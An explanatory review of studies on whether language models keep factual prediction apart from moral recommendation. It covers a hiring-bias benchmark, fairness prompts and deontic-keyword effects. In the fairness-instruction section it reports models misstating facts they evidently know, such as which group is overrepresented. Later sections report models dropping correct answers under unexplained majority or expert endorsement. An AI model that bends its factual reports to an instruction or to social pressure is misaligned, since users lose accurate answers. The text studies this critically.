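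Hiring is different because only one candidate can be picked. If employers chose the white candidate in 55% of otherwise identical pairs, the white candidate would be the best single guess every time. The benchmark based its choice of hiring pairs partly on field experiments that found gaps in how often employers call applicants back. GPT-5.5's equal predictions for all 150 hiring pairs are therefore the most likely case in the benchmark of an ideal distorting a forecast. But some of these answers may be refusals to guess, which would be unhelpful but would not misreport anything. A better test would ask for a percentage and compare it with the results of real field experiments.

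### Equal treatment as the target

The benchmark counts equal treatment as the right decision, following US anti-discrimination law and the field experiments it is modelled on. Supporters of affirmative action may think a decision-maker should favor the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal. Bhargava and colleagues argue that the separation score remains meaningful on either view, because it does not depend on which candidate a model favors.

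The score measures how much more often a model treats people equally when deciding than when predicting, which is narrower than whether it can tell the two questions apart. Suppose a model always predicts that the white candidate will be picked and always picks the Black candidate itself. It keeps prediction and recommendation completely apart, but its score is $0-0=0$ because it never treats the candidates equally. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in 64 of the 150 hiring pairs, predicting that one candidate would be picked and then picking the other. None of these pairs raised its score.

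### Candidate order, wording and the judge

The privileged candidate always came first in the main test, so a preference for the first candidate could look like a preference for privilege. To check this, the researchers reversed the order and scored the direction of each model's unequal decisions from +1 (always favouring the privileged candidate) to −1 (always favouring the marginalised one). In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with the marginalised candidate first. The two scores average about −0.11, a slight lean towards marginalised candidates. Half the difference between them is 0.80, a strong preference for whoever comes first. All six models favoured the first candidate when they had to choose.

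Reversing the order had less effect on the separation scores, changing the averages by at most 0.15 and leaving the ranking of the models the same.

Wording had more effect. The researchers wrote a simpler pair of prompts and removed one word at a time, using 20 scenarios per domain. Removing "should" made almost no difference, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. Removing "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's average from +0.51 to +0.06, although the question still began with "In the real world". Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third. Some models therefore separate prediction from recommendation only when the wording makes the difference very clear, and users' questions are often less clear than those in a benchmark.

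Scores also depend on details irrelevant to the question. When the researchers gave the candidates names, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell to +0.44 and its hiring score became slightly negative.

Using a model as judge seems to be a smaller problem. A person who couldn't see the judge's labels agreed with 98.8% of them in a sample of 720 answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agreed with 99.2%. The person was one of the paper's authors, but the task leaves little room for interpretation because it only requires comparing the outcomes given to two people. Two of the tested models and the model that wrote the scenarios are also versions of Claude, so it helps that a judge from another company reached nearly the same verdicts.

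### Factual answers under a fairness instruction

Questions with known answers give clearer evidence that an ideal can distort a model's account of the facts. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 16,000 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half are descriptive, such as which of two groups is overrepresented in an occupation. The others are normative, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts. Unlike the Amazon benchmark, this one does not include both kinds of question about the same case.

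Difference awareness is the ability to treat groups differently where there is good reason to. For questions where a difference matters, the score is the share of answers that name the right group. A model that always answers "neither" scores 0, and random guessing scores one third. A second score, contextual awareness, falls when a model treats groups differently where it shouldn't. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these.

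The researchers then added instructions that other teams had designed to reduce bias, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes. In nearly every case, difference awareness fell. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might now say that neither men nor women were. Its earlier answer showed that it had the information, but the instruction to be fair changed what it reported.

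The effect was larger on the normative questions than on the factual ones. One of the instructions also told models that it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic, so a model may have changed its answer to comply. The experiment shows that a request for fairness can distort factual answers, but it didn't measure how often they are distorted without such a request. The ten models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by such instructions.

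In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models that score low on the normative questions may still be able to recognise relevant differences. They think that models faced with a hard question about fairness fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. To test this, they had models first judge whether group membership should matter in the situation and then answer the question. They used ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna, and four sets of questions. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 cases.

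The improvement fits their explanation, but asking whether groups should be treated differently may simply make a model more likely to answer yes. Wang and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging difference awareness raised models' scores for it but lowered their scores for contextual awareness. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving models the correct answer to the first step didn't always improve their final answers, so failing to notice a relevant difference can't fully explain the errors.

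The normative questions also have contestable answers. The expected answer to the question about management analysts is that there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans. A model whose answers oppose affirmative action would get this wrong even if it gave the correct employment figures. The situations differ, but a model could lose points here for applying the same principle of equal treatment that earns points on the Amazon benchmark.

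### When "must" creates an obligation

To keep descriptions and prescriptions apart, a model has to recognise which is which. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models rely heavily on words such as "must", "should", "ought to" and "have to" to identify prescriptions. They added these words to about 440 sentences on everyday life, changing "I play with the boy's cars", for example, to "I must play with the boy's cars". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as expressing an obligation and 98% of the altered ones. For the other five models in the comparison, the share rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%.

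The word "must" affects people too, though apparently less. A hundred participants rated pairs of sentences for how clearly they implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The participants used a scale from 1 to 5, while GPT-4o's evidently started at 0, so the two changes are only roughly comparable.

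GPT-4o also missed obligations that the wording left implicit. Another set of sentences described people carrying out the duties of a role, such as a dog walker who takes dogs outside. When these sentences had no word like "must", GPT-4o identified an obligation in only 6% of them, and its average rating was 0.30, compared with 3.11 from people. Many norms in ordinary text are similarly implicit, as in the story of the woman whom a stranger makes pick up her flyer. A model that depends on explicit words to recognise norms may treat such a story only as a report of what happened.

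The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. In the main prompt, Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about duty and permission. A linguist might well apply the term to a sentence with "must" even if nobody has a real duty. When they instead asked whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models classified almost none of the everyday sentences as obligations, with or without the added words. The added words still affected other models' answers.

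The words also made little difference when models had to reason about a conflict. In one of 110 such scenarios, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has to leave town for a family emergency. Saying that the volunteer "must" help did not consistently make models more likely to insist that the volunteer help. The bias therefore matters less in practice, since a model can label a sentence as an obligation without applying it rigidly.

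Examples reduced the bias further. The researchers showed the models two sentences that expressed real obligations and two that only seemed to, and asked them for reasons. The average share of everyday sentences that six models mistook for obligations fell from 88% to 28%.

Models also need to reason consistently about the obligations they recognise. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they often draw inconsistent conclusions from logically related statements about what is obligatory, and that the subject matter affects their reasoning, as it does people's.

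### From common to acceptable

Researchers could test for the first error directly by telling a model that a practice is common or rare, asking it how acceptable the practice is, and asking people the same question. No published study seems to have done this with language models.

Comparing models with people matters because people also infer what is acceptable from what is common. Deutchman and colleagues reported in 2024 that people update their moral beliefs after learning what others do. Hart and colleagues cite another 2024 experiment, by Kuang and Bicchieri, in which telling people what they should do changed their view of a norm and their compliance with it more than telling them what others do. A model that judged a practice slightly more acceptable after being told it was common might therefore be reproducing a human habit, which would be a different problem from making the inference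 much more strongly than people do.

The closest test on models uses majority opinion in place of common behaviour. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two options each, then told them, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority endorsed one option. When the endorsements were strongly worded, models abandoned 37% of their correct moral answers if the wrong option was endorsed, and corrected 37% of their wrong ones if the right option was endorsed. On factual questions, they abandoned 32% of correct answers and corrected 40% of wrong ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly filter social pressure on factual questions but follow it blindly on moral ones.

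The conclusion about blindness is weak, because the models' original moral answers matched the answer key only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Even GPT-4o's matched it just 49% of the time, compared with 85% on the factual questions. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the key, its "correct" and "wrong" answers differ only by luck, and an endorsement of the other option should change both equally often. The experiment does show that an endorsement alone can change a model's moral answers, though the effect varied widely. Misleading endorsements changed 68% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers but only 13% of GPT-4o's.

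Changing an answer in this way isn't quite the error in question either, because if most people consider an act wrong, that is some evidence about its morality, or at least about the community's norms. How many people do it is usually weaker evidence, because people often do things they disapprove of. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) comes closer to testing pressure that carries no evidence. Four of its six models moved their votes further towards their peers' opinions when names were attached to the votes, although a name adds no information about which option is better. However, these tests measured agreement with peers, not judgments about whether a practice was morally acceptable.

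*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* provides indirect evidence that models don't simply infer what is right from what people do. Its dilemmas about reporting someone cover crimes from shoving a person in a hallway to serious assault, and culprits from strangers to close relatives. All six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically judged reporting to be right more than 90% of the time. They predicted much less often that people would report, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. In one case, o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

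When the models were asked what they themselves would do, their answers were closer to what they considered right than to what they expected people to do. The paper describes this as an inconsistency and raises the concern that it makes models socially insensitive. But a moral judgement needn't match a prediction, and a model that changed its judgement to match its prediction would make the error these models avoided.

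The accuracy of the predictions is less certain. To validate them, the researchers asked four people whether the crimes in 80 of the scenarios should be reported, but these moral judgements can't confirm a prediction of behaviour. The models also received each question separately, and no prompt told them how common reporting is. The models might still be swayed by a user who argued that everybody covers for a friend.
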